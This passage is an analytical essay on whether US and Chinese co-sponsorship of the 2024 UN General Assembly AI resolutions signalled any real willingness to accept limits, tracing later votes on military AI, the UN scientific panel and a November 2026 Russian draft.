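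Fu would probably have demanded much the same thing without the July resolution, but because the US had co-sponsored it, he could quote its wording in his complaint. On 24 June, a week before the Assembly adopted the resolution, China's Ministry of Commerce had already declared its "resolute opposition" to the rule and reserved "the right to take countermeasures", according to the South China Morning Post's *China contemplates ‘countermeasures’ after US takes steps to curb outbound tech* (2024).

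The Treasury issued the final rule on 28 October 2024, less than four months after Fu had asked the United States to withdraw it, and the rule took effect on 2 January 2025. It applied only to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's summary, *Long-Awaited U.S. Outbound Investment Regime Published, Will Become Effective January 2, 2025* (2024). National Law Review reported that the Treasury had made some changes since June but kept much of its proposed framework. A rule aimed at a single country discriminates in the ordinary sense of the word, so if the American signature had limited American policy at all, one would expect to see the effect here.

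Congress then made the restrictions harder to undo. Biden had relied on emergency powers, so a later president could have cancelled his order without Congress. The COINS Act put the programme into statute on 18 December 2025, as part of the annual defence bill. According to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025), the act will also extend the programme to more technologies and to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela (Venezuela only while the Maduro government ruled it). Cuba and Iran had been among the first sponsors of the July resolution. According to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*, the Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to write new regulations, and the existing ones remain in force until it does.

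The Biden administration widened its controls on chip exports to China in December 2024 to cover the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on. In 2025 the Trump administration partly loosened the controls, letting Nvidia sell some chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. That was a commercial deal, and nothing suggests that it was connected to the July 2024 resolution.

### China's rules and practices

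China ran a different risk, because the March resolution's human rights language is hard to reconcile with China's own AI rules. Its measures on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) took effect in August 2023. They forbid content "inciting subversion of state power" or "damaging the national image", according to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution*. Data Center Knowledge raised the issue in its story on the resolution, noting that China wanted such systems to "adhere to the core socialist values", but it wrote as if the requirement had not yet taken effect.

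The March resolution recalls the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects the freedom to seek and share information. A critic could therefore argue that a chatbot that follows China's rules can't comply with human rights law. China could reply that the Declaration also permits limits to protect public order, and nobody was responsible for deciding between the two arguments.

China kept the ban after signing. In July 2024, the month of its own resolution, the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials were testing companies' models on politically sensitive questions. China did change other rules. Restrictions on face recognition took effect in June 2025, and a broader duty to label AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. The labelling duty closely resembles one of the measures in the March resolution. But China had published a draft of the face recognition rules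 in August 2023 and had required labels on some synthetic media since January 2023, so it would probably have made both changes without the resolution.

On the day the US-led resolution was adopted, Roll Call's *UN passes US-led resolution on AI technologies* (2024) said it was unclear what effect, "if any", the text would have on China's reported use of AI to suppress dissent among the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in Xinjiang. There has been no public sign of an effect since.

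China didn't treat the July text as a limit on its economic policy, either. On 1 July 2026, exactly two years after the Assembly adopted that text, China introduced its own outbound investment rules to keep AI, advanced technology and data from flowing abroad. Seo reports in the South Korean newspaper Herald Business that the rules ban indirect technology transfers and that violators may have their assets seized. Chinese researchers have also proposed export controls on 63 technologies, aimed at the United States. Sponsoring a call for an open business environment thus left China free to close off part of its own, although the rules responded to a harsher rivalry and don't show what China intended in 2024.

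### Wording and prestige

Both governments made concessions on wording, but mostly in the resolution each had drafted rather than in the one it co-sponsored. The Americans accepted most of the edits that China, Russia and Cuba suggested in March. In July, China Daily (2024) quoted Fu as saying that China had "actively taken on board" other members' reasonable suggestions. Edits like these made each text easier for the rival to sign. They may have been a real sacrifice for the main sponsor, but they show how much it wanted many co-sponsors, not whether it was ready to limit its own AI.

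Neither government had to make concessions on military AI, which the Biden administration had decided to discuss separately, an official told Roll Call.

The only thing each government clearly gave the other was prestige, and China arguably gave more. According to Roll Call, the US resolution in March was based on voluntary commitments the White House had obtained in July 2023 from American companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. By signing, China helped its rival spread an American approach to AI three months before it could be sure of anything in return.

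The United States co-sponsored China's resolution in return in July. Days later Dai Bing, China's deputy ambassador to the UN, told a briefing in Shanghai that China had succeeded in "making a Chinese proposal into an international consensus", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024). He also called the resolution a milestone in global AI governance. American support made the claim of consensus easier to make, although the resolution had more than 140 co-sponsors and would have been a success without it. Zhang played down that support by calling the United States a "last-minute addition", much as Bloomberg described China's part in the March resolution.

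Each government gave the other some credit by co-sponsoring its resolution and received about as much in return, so neither seems to have lost much prestige.

### Reactions at home

In the United States, Congress would be the domestic audience best able to punish a broken promise, but news coverage of the endorsements gives no sign that lawmakers were interested. Roll Call, which mainly covers Congress, quoted several administration officials on the March resolution but no members. An isolated speech in the congressional record wouldn't matter much, since a president has little to fear from criticism that hardly anyone notices.

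Some Americans worried about the UN's wording on AI that year, but their concern seems to have centred on the Global Digital Compact. A September news release on Publicnow (2024) described a perception that foreign governments with a history of surveillance were shaping the compact, but said American policy and the UN's recommendations were "largely aligned". The dispute was about whether the United States should accept such language, and neither side was demanding that the government honour the July resolution.

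Congress cared much more about investment in China, and it wanted restrictions. Biden issued his 2023 order after several attempts to pass a law had failed, according to Blank Rome's *The COINS Act*, and Congress passed its own version of the programme two years later. Lawmakers might well have punished an administration that dropped the rule to satisfy a UN resolution, and they had no evident wish to punish one that kept it. Ignoring Fu's reading of the July text was therefore politically safer for an American president than following it.

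Chinese official media treated the July resolution as a national achievement and reported Fu's demands on the United States at length, but they said much less about what China had accepted. Zhang's article mentioned near the end, as background, that China had signed the March text, and it left out the human rights language. China's state media rarely hold the government to promises it makes abroad, and Chinese citizens can't vote it out for breaking them.

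The people most likely to hold China to the human rights paragraph were foreigners. The nine rights groups that commended the paragraph also urged states, in the same joint statement, to put it into practice. Derechos Digitales, one of the nine, published the statement as *Finding the good in the first UN General Assembly resolution*. None of the groups is Chinese, and the Chinese government has often dismissed criticism from groups like them.

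### Whether an unwilling government would have paid more

Defenders of the endorsements could fairly argue that signing had some cost, even if it was small. China signed human rights wording that critics can quote against its censorship and surveillance. The United States signed wording that Fu used against its investment rule the same day. Diplomats spend hours arguing over such phrases, presumably because they think the phrases matter, and a government that stayed silent would have been less exposed to this kind of criticism.

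Neither government was accepting much that was new, so even the best case for saying that each gave something up is only partly right. The United States had put almost the same words about the business environment into its own resolution in March. China wrote human rights language into its July draft and, according to the United Nations summary, told the Assembly when introducing the draft that AI systems should help to promote and protect human rights. China may have included the language to win American support, but a government that strongly objected to those words is unlikely to have volunteered to present them.

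How much signing hurt a government also matters less than whether it would have hurt one unwilling to agree limits on the most powerful AI systems more. The human rights paragraph embarrasses China because of how it treats its own citizens. A Chinese government that was ready to agree such limits could censor just as much as one that wasn't, and signing would have embarrassed both equally. Restraint in surveillance itself would be an exception if anyone other than the signing government could decide which systems the paragraph covered. A government planning to expand its surveillance would then have had more to fear from the paragraph than one planning to cut back.

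The American case is less clear. An administration that hoped to trade its chip and investment controls for Chinese restraint would face Fu's criticism only until it made the trade, while one that meant to keep them permanently would face it indefinitely. Signing would then be slightly worse for the administration unwilling to bargain, as the defender's argument requires. But a willing administration would also have reason to keep the controls, since they are among the few things it could offer China in a bargain or use to enforce one, and it might dislike the criticism just as much. Any difference between the two was probably tiny. The United States signed ten days after proposing the investment rule and finished the rule within four months, which suggests it didn't expect its signature to hinder the rule.

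## Whether co-sponsorship separates willing from unwilling states

Co-sponsoring a resolution demands almost nothing of a government, but it can still be informative if governments that would refuse limits on AI tend not to do it. Research on the General Assembly shows how readily states co-sponsor drafts in general and why they usually do so. Votes and declarations on military AI show how the American and Chinese governments behaved when a text came closer to limiting something they might want to keep.

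### How often states agree and co-sponsor

Seabra and Mesquita (2022), in *Beyond roll-call voting*, traced 2,518 draft resolutions from 2009 to 2019 through all their revisions, recording which states sponsored each one and when. The Assembly adopted 53% of them without a vote and voted on 29%, so about two thirds of the drafts it decided on passed without a vote. (The dataset omits nearly 1,000 documents that named no state as a sponsor, so the share for all drafts may differ somewhat.)

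The share of resolutions put to a vote also varies by subject. Earlier research cited by Seabra and Mesquita found that resolutions on disarmament go to a vote about three times as often as those on development. In 2025 the First Committee, where all members consider disarmament and security before the full Assembly does, voted on 49 of its 63 drafts, according to the United Nations.

Both AI resolutions were about development and excluded military uses, so adoption without a vote was the normal outcome. The General Assembly adopted the July text at the same meeting as resolutions on World Fair Play Day and World Kiswahili Language Day. A government's silence on AI capacity-building is about as poor a guide to its AI policy as its silence on the Kiswahili text is to its language policy.

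States are more selective about co-sponsoring a draft than about staying silent on it. *Estimating ideal points from UN General Assembly sponsorship data* (Mesquita, Martins and Seabra, 2022), which uses the same data, found that the average member sponsored around 875 drafts over the period, or 35% of the total. The United States sponsored 575, or 23%, fewer than Liechtenstein.

Neither study reports how often the United States and China sponsored the same draft. They did so at most 575 times, and probably far fewer, because China routinely took part in Group of 77 drafts. Two joint sponsorships on one subject in just over three months therefore look unusual. But both AI drafts had more than 120 sponsors, and states that rarely sponsor drafts together are most likely to do so when there are that many sponsors.

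The United States doesn't co-sponsor every harmless resolution. In December 2021 China led the customary resolution asking states to observe a truce during the Winter Olympics, which Beijing was about to host. The United States was not among its 173 co-sponsors, and a few days later the Biden administration announced a diplomatic boycott of the Games. The truce resolution asked even less of the United States than the July 2024 AI resolution did, so the administration probably made different decisions on the two because of how it wanted to deal with China at the time.

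### What sponsorship adds to voting records

Seabra and Mesquita write that a state may sponsor a draft because it wants the policy the draft recommends, or because it wants to build a relationship with the other sponsors. They note that some governments may support resolutions against the death penalty while using it at home. The relationship is often the more important reason, because the Assembly can't enforce what it adopts.

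To tell the two apart, they measure how early a state joined a draft and how many others joined it. An early signature on a short list suggests that the state cares about the subject. They combine the two measures into a weight:

weight = 100 × priority / final number of sponsors

Priority is 3 for an original sponsor, 1 for a state that joined at the last opportunity and 2 for any other sponsor. The March resolution had 123 sponsors, so US sponsorship has a weight of about 2.4 and Chinese sponsorship about 0.8. The July resolution had just over 140 sponsors, so US sponsorship has a weight of about 0.7. If China and the United States had tabled a draft with eight other states and nobody else had joined, each state's sponsorship would have had a weight of 30.

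When Seabra and Mesquita counted every shared signature equally, the Assembly's members fell into the familiar blocs of North and South. Giving less weight to late signatures on drafts with many sponsors split those blocs into four smaller groups.

The formula is probably too harsh when applied to the AI resolutions. China signed late in March, but the American ambassador had been seeking its support since December. A rival's name on a long list of co-sponsors also attracts more attention than Luxembourg's. Still, neither the timing nor the other co-sponsors suggest that either government treated the other's draft as a priority of its own.

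Whether a state co-sponsors a draft also depends on who has already signed. Seabra and Mesquita found that early American sponsorship attracted NATO members and countries that relied on American aid or trade more than it attracted others. The evidence for Chinese influence was weaker. Iran joined only ten drafts that the United States had already sponsored, out of more than 2,500. So co-sponsorship does separate states to some extent, but by their willingness to associate themselves with a particular government.

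Mesquita and colleagues tried to place every state on a single scale using its sponsorships. In similar studies of votes, the United States sits at one extreme, as the leader of the Western camp. On the sponsorship scale it sits closer to the middle, mainly because it sponsors so few drafts. The scale turned out to measure how active states were and which groups they worked with. They also warn that a missing signature can mean opposition, ignorance or lack of interest, and that their method can't separate ritual drafts from meaningful cooperation.

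### Votes on autonomous weapons and military AI

States have been more divided over AI in weapons. Since 2023, Austria has led a yearly resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems. Computer Weekly (2023) describes these systems as able to select and engage targets with little or no human intervention. The Netherlands and South Korea began a broader series on military AI in 2024, and in 2025 Mexico led a resolution on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. The table gives the counts in the First Committee.

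| Resolution | What it asked for | For, against, abstaining | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 (78/241) | A UN report on states' views | 164, 5, 8 | For | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 (79/62) | Talks in New York open to all states | 161, 3, 13 | For | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | Completed elements of an agreement, with a view to negotiations | 156, 5, 8 | Against | Abstained |
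| Military AI, 2024 (79/239) | A UN report on states' views | 165, 2, 6 | For | For |
| Military AI, 2025 (80/58) | Further discussions among states | 166, 5, 5 | Against | For |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 (80/23) | Human control over nuclear command systems | 115, 8, 44 | Against | Did not oppose |

Austria and its partners asked for more each year in their resolutions on autonomous weapons. *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, notes that the 2024 text led to the first talks in New York to include all states. A year later, the Assembly called for work on the elements of an agreement, with a view to future negotiations, according to the campaign's *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Support fell by eight votes over those two years but recovered to 163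 in 2026, according to its *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Among states in general, asking for more had little effect on support.

Co-sponsorship had no visible effect on China, which abstained every time. China says it favours a ban on autonomous weapons, but it defines the unacceptable ones so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. For example, they would have to be impossible to stop once launched and able to change their own behaviour in unexpected ways. China also wants the negotiations to take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

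The Biden administration also preferred Geneva as the forum and opposed a binding treaty, but it voted for the 2023 and 2024 texts. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) lists the three states that opposed the 2024 text in the full Assembly (Belarus, North Korea and Russia) and the 15 that abstained, including China, India, Israel and Iran.

In 2025 the United States changed its vote on both series of resolutions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States and Russia also opposed both of the other texts adopted on 6 November. The arrival of a new administration that rejected most UN work on governing AI explains the American changes better than the wording of the resolutions does. Tougher wording might account for the vote on autonomous weapons, but the broader text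 on military AI asked for little more than the one the United States had supported a year earlier.

The two texts adopted that day allow a cleaner comparison, because the same states voted on both. The general text on military AI received 166 votes in favor, with five abstentions. The one on nuclear command received 115, with 44 abstentions. Support was lower for the more specific and more dangerous subject. But countries that rely on American nuclear protection often abstain on nuclear resolutions because of a long-running dispute over disarmament, so some of the difference probably had nothing to do with AI.

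Most of the states that voted for these texts have no advanced military AI to give up. They sacrificed little by voting this way, much as states did by co-sponsoring the 2024 resolutions, so the large majorities are weak evidence of what the two leading powers would accept.

### Summits and declarations outside the Assembly

Governments have also discussed military AI at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea started. The United States published its own declaration at the first summit.

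| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| American political declaration, opened for endorsement in November 2023 | Led | Did not endorse |
| Blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Agreed | Agreed |
| Pathways to action, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

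The call to action in The Hague was a general appeal for responsible use. The Seoul blueprint, which about 60 countries endorsed, gave more detail on practical matters such as risk assessments and human control. China signed the call to action but not the blueprint. Since the forum and most of the participants were the same, this is some of the better evidence that China's support fell as the texts became more demanding. It isn't conclusive, because China's relations with South Korea or a particular phrase could also have mattered.

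The American declaration is useful for a different comparison. It is not binding, but it includes fairly definite measures. Under it, governments should review new weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses of AI, test their systems, and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024.

China declined to endorse that declaration but co-sponsored the American resolution on civilian AI four months after the declaration opened. So China was willing to put its name to an American initiative about development, but not to one about armed forces. But China had also negotiated changes to the wording of the resolution, whereas the declaration was largely the work of the United States and its partners.

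By the A Coruña summit, the United States had stopped endorsing too. Only 35 of the 85 countries there signed the summit's list of 20 principles. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but didn't want to restrict themselves while rivals pressed ahead. If he was right, some of the 50 that didn't sign may have been willing to accept limits alongside their rivals, but a voluntary list gave them no reason to expect their rivals to accept any.

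### Human control over nuclear weapons

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and said that both countries should develop military AI prudently. Both governments included these points in their published accounts of the meeting.

This doesn't fit the idea that support falls as texts become more demanding. The statement concerned the most dangerous weapons either country has and named something both would forgo. In that respect it is closer to Gilpatric's promise about orbital bombs than to either AI resolution. China agreed to it about two months after declining to endorse the Seoul blueprint.

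A likely reason is that neither leader wanted to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, which is what the statement ruled out. A president who did so would give up his own power to decide and risk destroying his country through a software error. The United States had already made the same commitment in 2022, together with Britain and France. China had apparently made no comparable public promise, so its agreement was more informative than the American one.

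The statement is decent evidence that neither government planned to automate the launch decision, but weak evidence about anything else. A government determined to win the race in AI would have almost as much reason to keep machines away from that decision as one ready to slow down. The statement doesn't cover AI that detects incoming missiles or recommends targets, where a mistake could mislead the people who decide. The two governments also didn't agree on any way to verify compliance.

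A year later, the United States voted against the Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. The resolution stressed the need to ensure that "human control and oversight is maintained" over these systems (UN General Assembly, 2025). Congress had written a similar principle into law in December 2024, and it was still American policy at the time of the vote, so the vote does not show that the United States had changed its mind about human control.

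The resolution's wording suggests other explanations. Biden and Xi had spoken only of the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the resolution covers command, control and communications systems as a whole, including parts that a military might want to automate for speed. Its supporters also wanted governments to report voluntarily on the measures they take, and they described human control as necessary "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", a goal that nuclear-armed states accept in principle but dislike being pressed on. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an article from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, describes the resolution as a cautious step limited by rivalry and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

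### Reading a refusal

The United States has opposed a text whose central principle is its own policy, so a vote against restraint, or an abstention, doesn't always mean that a government is unwilling to accept limits. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine were among the states that abstained on autonomous weapons in 2024. Ukraine was fighting a Russian invasion partly with drones, and the other four border Russia, which opposed the text. All five might well accept limits that Russia also accepted, but they had little reason to do so before Russia did.

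Some refusals reflect a government's view of the UN more than its view of AI. In October 2026 the First Committee voted 178 to 1 for a resolution on the illegal trade in small arms, which it had adopted without a vote every year from 2022 to 2025. The United States cast the only vote against, according to 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026), a Japanese news report. When a government votes alone on small arms, its vote against a text on AI reveals less about its view of AI. The United States did, however, join the consensus on information security in 2025, though its *Explanation of vote* on several security texts insisted that a new UN body on the subject must not add "exorbitant costs".

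Objections to the forum are harder to assess, because a government that dislikes a proposal can always say that some other body should handle it. For military AI, governments have a growing number of bodies to choose from. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes recent UN discussions as one more forum, and in October 2026 the UN announced another initiative (ABC News, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, 2026).

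One test of such an objection is what the government does in the forum it says it prefers. For autonomous weapons that forum is Geneva, where governments ended a round of talks in November 2026 by agreeing to keep talking but made no firm commitment to limit the weapons, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and noted that it left open whether any future rules would be binding. So the choice of forum can't fully explain American resistance, which was at least partly to the limits themselves. However, rejecting a treaty that many states would be free not to join is different from rejecting a bargain with China.

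China's abstentions are more ambiguous. China voted for both general texts on military AI, agreed to the nuclear statement and says it wants a ban on some autonomous weapons. But it has defined those weapons narrowly and avoided the more specific documents. A government might behave this way because it wants limits only on its own terms, or because it wants to look responsible without giving anything up.

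These positions would have been hard to predict from the list of co-sponsors in March 2024. Russia didn't co-sponsor the resolution and later opposed almost every text on military AI. But Mexico didn't co-sponsor it either, and it led the resolution on nuclear command, the most demanding of the Assembly's texts. China co-sponsored the March resolution and then mostly abstained on autonomous weapons. The United States wrote that resolution, supported the military texts in 2024 and opposed them in 2025.

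A fuller test would compare how all 123 sponsors and the 70 other members voted on each military text. The result would be hard to apply to the United States and China, because few other states have advanced AI that they could choose to limit.

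## Whether the mutual support lasted

The United States and China stayed on the same side on civilian AI at the UN until the end of 2024, but began to disagree in 2025, after Donald Trump succeeded Biden. By December 2026, the United States had voted against three UN texts on AI or digital technology that China voted for. It had also announced a direct dialogue with China on AI.

| Date | Decision | For, against, abstaining | United States | China |
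|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | No vote | Accepted | Accepted |
| August 2025 | Rules for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI | No vote | Let it pass | Supported |
| November 2025 | Information technology for development (in committee) | 174, 2, 1 | Against | For |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's members | 117, 2, 2 | Against | For |
| November 2026 | Russian draft on the panel and dialogue (in committee) | 79, 57, 47 | Against | For |

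### The panel and the dialogue

Both 2024 resolutions had referred to the planned Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote on 22 September 2024. In it, governments agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and begin a global dialogue on how to govern the technology.

The Biden administration kept working on AI through the UN until shortly before it left office. In December 2024, Blinken chaired a Security Council meeting on the subject, where the British diplomat Kariuki thanked him for American leadership on AI governance, including the March resolution (*AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*).

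The compact left the details of the panel and the dialogue open, and diplomats spent several months of 2025 negotiating them in New York, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The UN General Assembly settled them in resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and write one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The dialogue is a meeting of up to two days a year, open to governments and others, after which two co-chairs write a summary. Neither can make rules, and both are limited to non-military AI.

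The Assembly cited the March and July resolutions in the new text. The text's list of topics for the dialogue begins with "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, the US phrase from March, and goes on to capacity-building, China's main subject in July. Language that both governments had supported in 2024 thus became part of the UN's regular work.

By then the Trump administration had been in office for seven months, and it let the resolution pass. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025) confirms that the Assembly acted by consensus. American diplomats were willing to challenge another text that morning. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, they demanded a vote on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and lost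 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions. The same summary reports no American objection to the AI text.

China gave its support through its usual negotiating partners, the Group of 77. Iraq, speaking for the group and China, thanked the diplomats who had led a "complex and evolving negotiation process" (Group of 77, 2025).

### American opposition from September 2025

Four weeks later, on 24 September, the Security Council held another debate on AI. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, said the United States "totally" rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". China's representative, Ma Zhaoxu, supported a central role for the UN. An NBC News report, *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*, contrasts the American position with the views of many other governments. The Stimson Center,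 a Washington research institute, noted that the tone of the American position had changed.

Kratsios also rejected one of the main reasons for wanting limits. According to CSIS, he called existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity, an "ideological fixation". When the Assembly adopted the March resolution, Harris had said governments should address catastrophic risk. The two administrations therefore disagreed about the dangers of AI as well as about the UN.

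The same week, governments formally launched the global dialogue in New York. Axios (2025) warned that the United States might not be part of any global agreement on dealing with future AI disasters. In October the US government called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive", and then began voting against the Assembly's texts on military AI.

The United States cast its first recorded vote against a civilian text on 26 November 2025, opposing a draft on information and communications technologies for sustainable development. The vote took place in the Second Committee, where all members consider economic and development questions before the full Assembly does. The UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025) records 174 votes in favour, including China's. Only Argentina and the United States voted against the draft, and Israel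 abstained.

This vote is little evidence of American views on AI in particular. The same list shows that the United States also voted against resolutions on consumer product safety, trade, debt and the international financial system, so the administration probably has general objections to the UN's development work.

The vote on the scientific panel is better evidence, because the panel deals only with AI. On 12 February 2026 the United States requested a recorded vote in the Assembly on appointing the 40 people the Secretary-General had recommended. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with the United States, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 members didn't vote, so support was less complete than the ratio suggests. But even Israel, which had abstained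 in November, joined a European Union statement welcoming the panel.

The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, objected partly to the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members, AP (2026) reported. The Secretary-General replied that he had picked them from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review by three UN bodies. They include two Americans and two Chinese, and the resolution allows no more than two members from any one country.

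Her main objection was that the panel and the dialogue were "a significant overreach" of the UN's powers. She said the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. It's hard to see what authority a panel could take over by writing a non-prescriptive report. The dialogue supports her argument slightly more, since the co-chairs of its second meeting, in New York in 2027, must consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. But the resolution that the United States had let through in August already included that task.

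China's delegate asked the panel to treat capacity-building, a priority China had promoted in July 2024, as a "core issue". Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote. Later that month, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) repeated that the United States rejected global governance of AI and added that governance "must be local".

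The dialogue held its first full meeting in Geneva in 2026, co-chaired by El Salvador and Estonia. The meeting is a poor test of US or Chinese support because it ends with a summary by the co-chairs, which governments do not have to accept. The capacity-building report that the July resolution requested from the Secretary-General is a poor test for the same reason.

### A proposal for mandatory testing

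Other governments became more interested in AI as American support for the UN's work on it fell. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports that 128 delegations raised AI in their speeches that September, up from five delegations four years earlier.

In the same month, Finland and Norway led a UN declaration in which 22 countries called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI systems before release. The countries also raised the possibility of an oversight body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Neither the United States nor China signed, according to Mills (2026), *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*. Mills is careless on other points, so this needs better confirmation.

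If the account is right, China's decision not to sign shows that it would not accept just any UN text on AI. It had voted for every UN text on civilian AI since 2024 that came to a recorded vote, but none of those would have restricted its developers as mandatory testing would have. China may have stayed out because of the testing, the inspectors or the European authorship. Britain didn't sign either, although it had hosted the Bletchley summit and runs one of the best-known government bodies for testing AI.

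### The Russian draft of November 2026

Two months later, Russia asked the Second Committee to review the first year of the panel and the dialogue. Its 13-paragraph draft would have the Assembly affirm the UN's central role in discussing civilian AI, support the two new bodies, and call for technology transfer and stronger "digital sovereignty", meaning a country's control over its own technology and data. *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, also quotes a passage, close to the 2024 wording, on respecting human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems.

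The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. China voted in favour, as did Brazil, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar, according to the Russian parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета's *В ООН одобрили российский проект резолюции по управлению ИИ* (2026). The United States, EU members, Britain, Canada and Japan were among those against.

Reports differ on the number of abstentions, though the outcome is the same either way. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on the UN's press release, gives 47. Russian outlets give 42, but they all seem to have taken it from the Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov or the state news agency TASS, so their agreement adds little evidence. The larger figure is probably right, because it means 183 states took part, the same number as in a vote on sand and dust storms at that meeting, while the smaller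 figure means only 178 did. However, a trade resolution at the same meeting also drew 47 abstentions, and someone could have copied the number across.

EconoTimes also gets the date of the vote slightly wrong. It gives 25 November, the date of the UN's release, but Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reported the result at 04:49 GMT that day, when it was still 24 November in New York.

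The decision isn't final. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December, and no vote had been reported by 5 December. The Assembly usually confirms what its committees approve, since the same states vote in both, but a different result is more likely with a margin of 22 votes than with the wider margins of earlier AI texts.

Many of the objections that EconoTimes reported were to procedure:

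- Ireland's delegate objected on the European Union's behalf that the text went back on an earlier commitment and was meant to steer a separate UN digital process, which governments hadn't yet discussed in substance.
- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said that its concerns were mainly procedural.
- Britain pointed out that the text lacked consensus.
- Mexico voted for the draft but asked states to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue.

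Russia denied creating a duplicate process. *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, reports Chumakov as saying that some delegations had accused Russia of setting up parallel talks and quoting selectively from the co-chairs' summary of the first dialogue. He said Russia had removed the most contentious passages in response.

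The United States objected to the draft's content, saying that it favoured particular technologies and approaches instead of treating them equally, according to EconoTimes. It was probably referring to open-source AI, since Chumakov said other delegations had complained that the draft paid it too much attention. Open-source AI is a commercial issue between the two countries as well as a development issue, because the best models that anyone can download are Chinese.

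Chumakov, by contrast, said some states voted against because they didn't want to give priority to helping developing countries, or to express concern that a few companies and governments controlled the technology. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't explain why Zambia, among the first sponsors of both 2024 resolutions, abstained. Its delegate said developing countries had no secured funding to take part properly in the second dialogue, a complaint that a declaration of support for the dialogue did not address.

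The 57 governments that voted against the text in November had partly opposed reasons, so their votes are not a good measure of opposition to UN work on AI. European governments had welcomed the panel in February, and they voted against a text meant to support it mostly because they disliked how Russia had gone about it. Some were presumably also reluctant to vote for any Russian initiative while Russia was at war with Ukraine. The United States objected to the panel itself.

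The vote also doesn't directly test American and Chinese support for each other, because neither country led the draft. Парламентская газета names Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors, but not China. China voted for a divisive Russian resolution but apparently didn't co-sponsor it, which would fit a government that wants to lead on AI at the UN without appearing to break consensus there.

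### Direct talks between the two governments

The United States opposed the UN's role but not every kind of international cooperation. In June 2026, Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported that State Department official Jacob Helberg saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on some issues. He was speaking about allies, but three months later the administration began cooperating with China.

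Axios reported in September 2026 that, after a summit, the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents. Such a channel could let officials in one country quickly ask the other whether a dangerous event was an accident, an attack or a system its owners had lost control of. A year earlier, Axios had warned that the United States might have no part in global agreements on AI disasters. The dialogue and channel were a start toward an agreement with China, the rival the United States most needed to reach, but they were arranged outside the UN.

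Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in a December 2026 article, *The AI arms race has a new front*, that Trump said the two leaders had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account of the meeting, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

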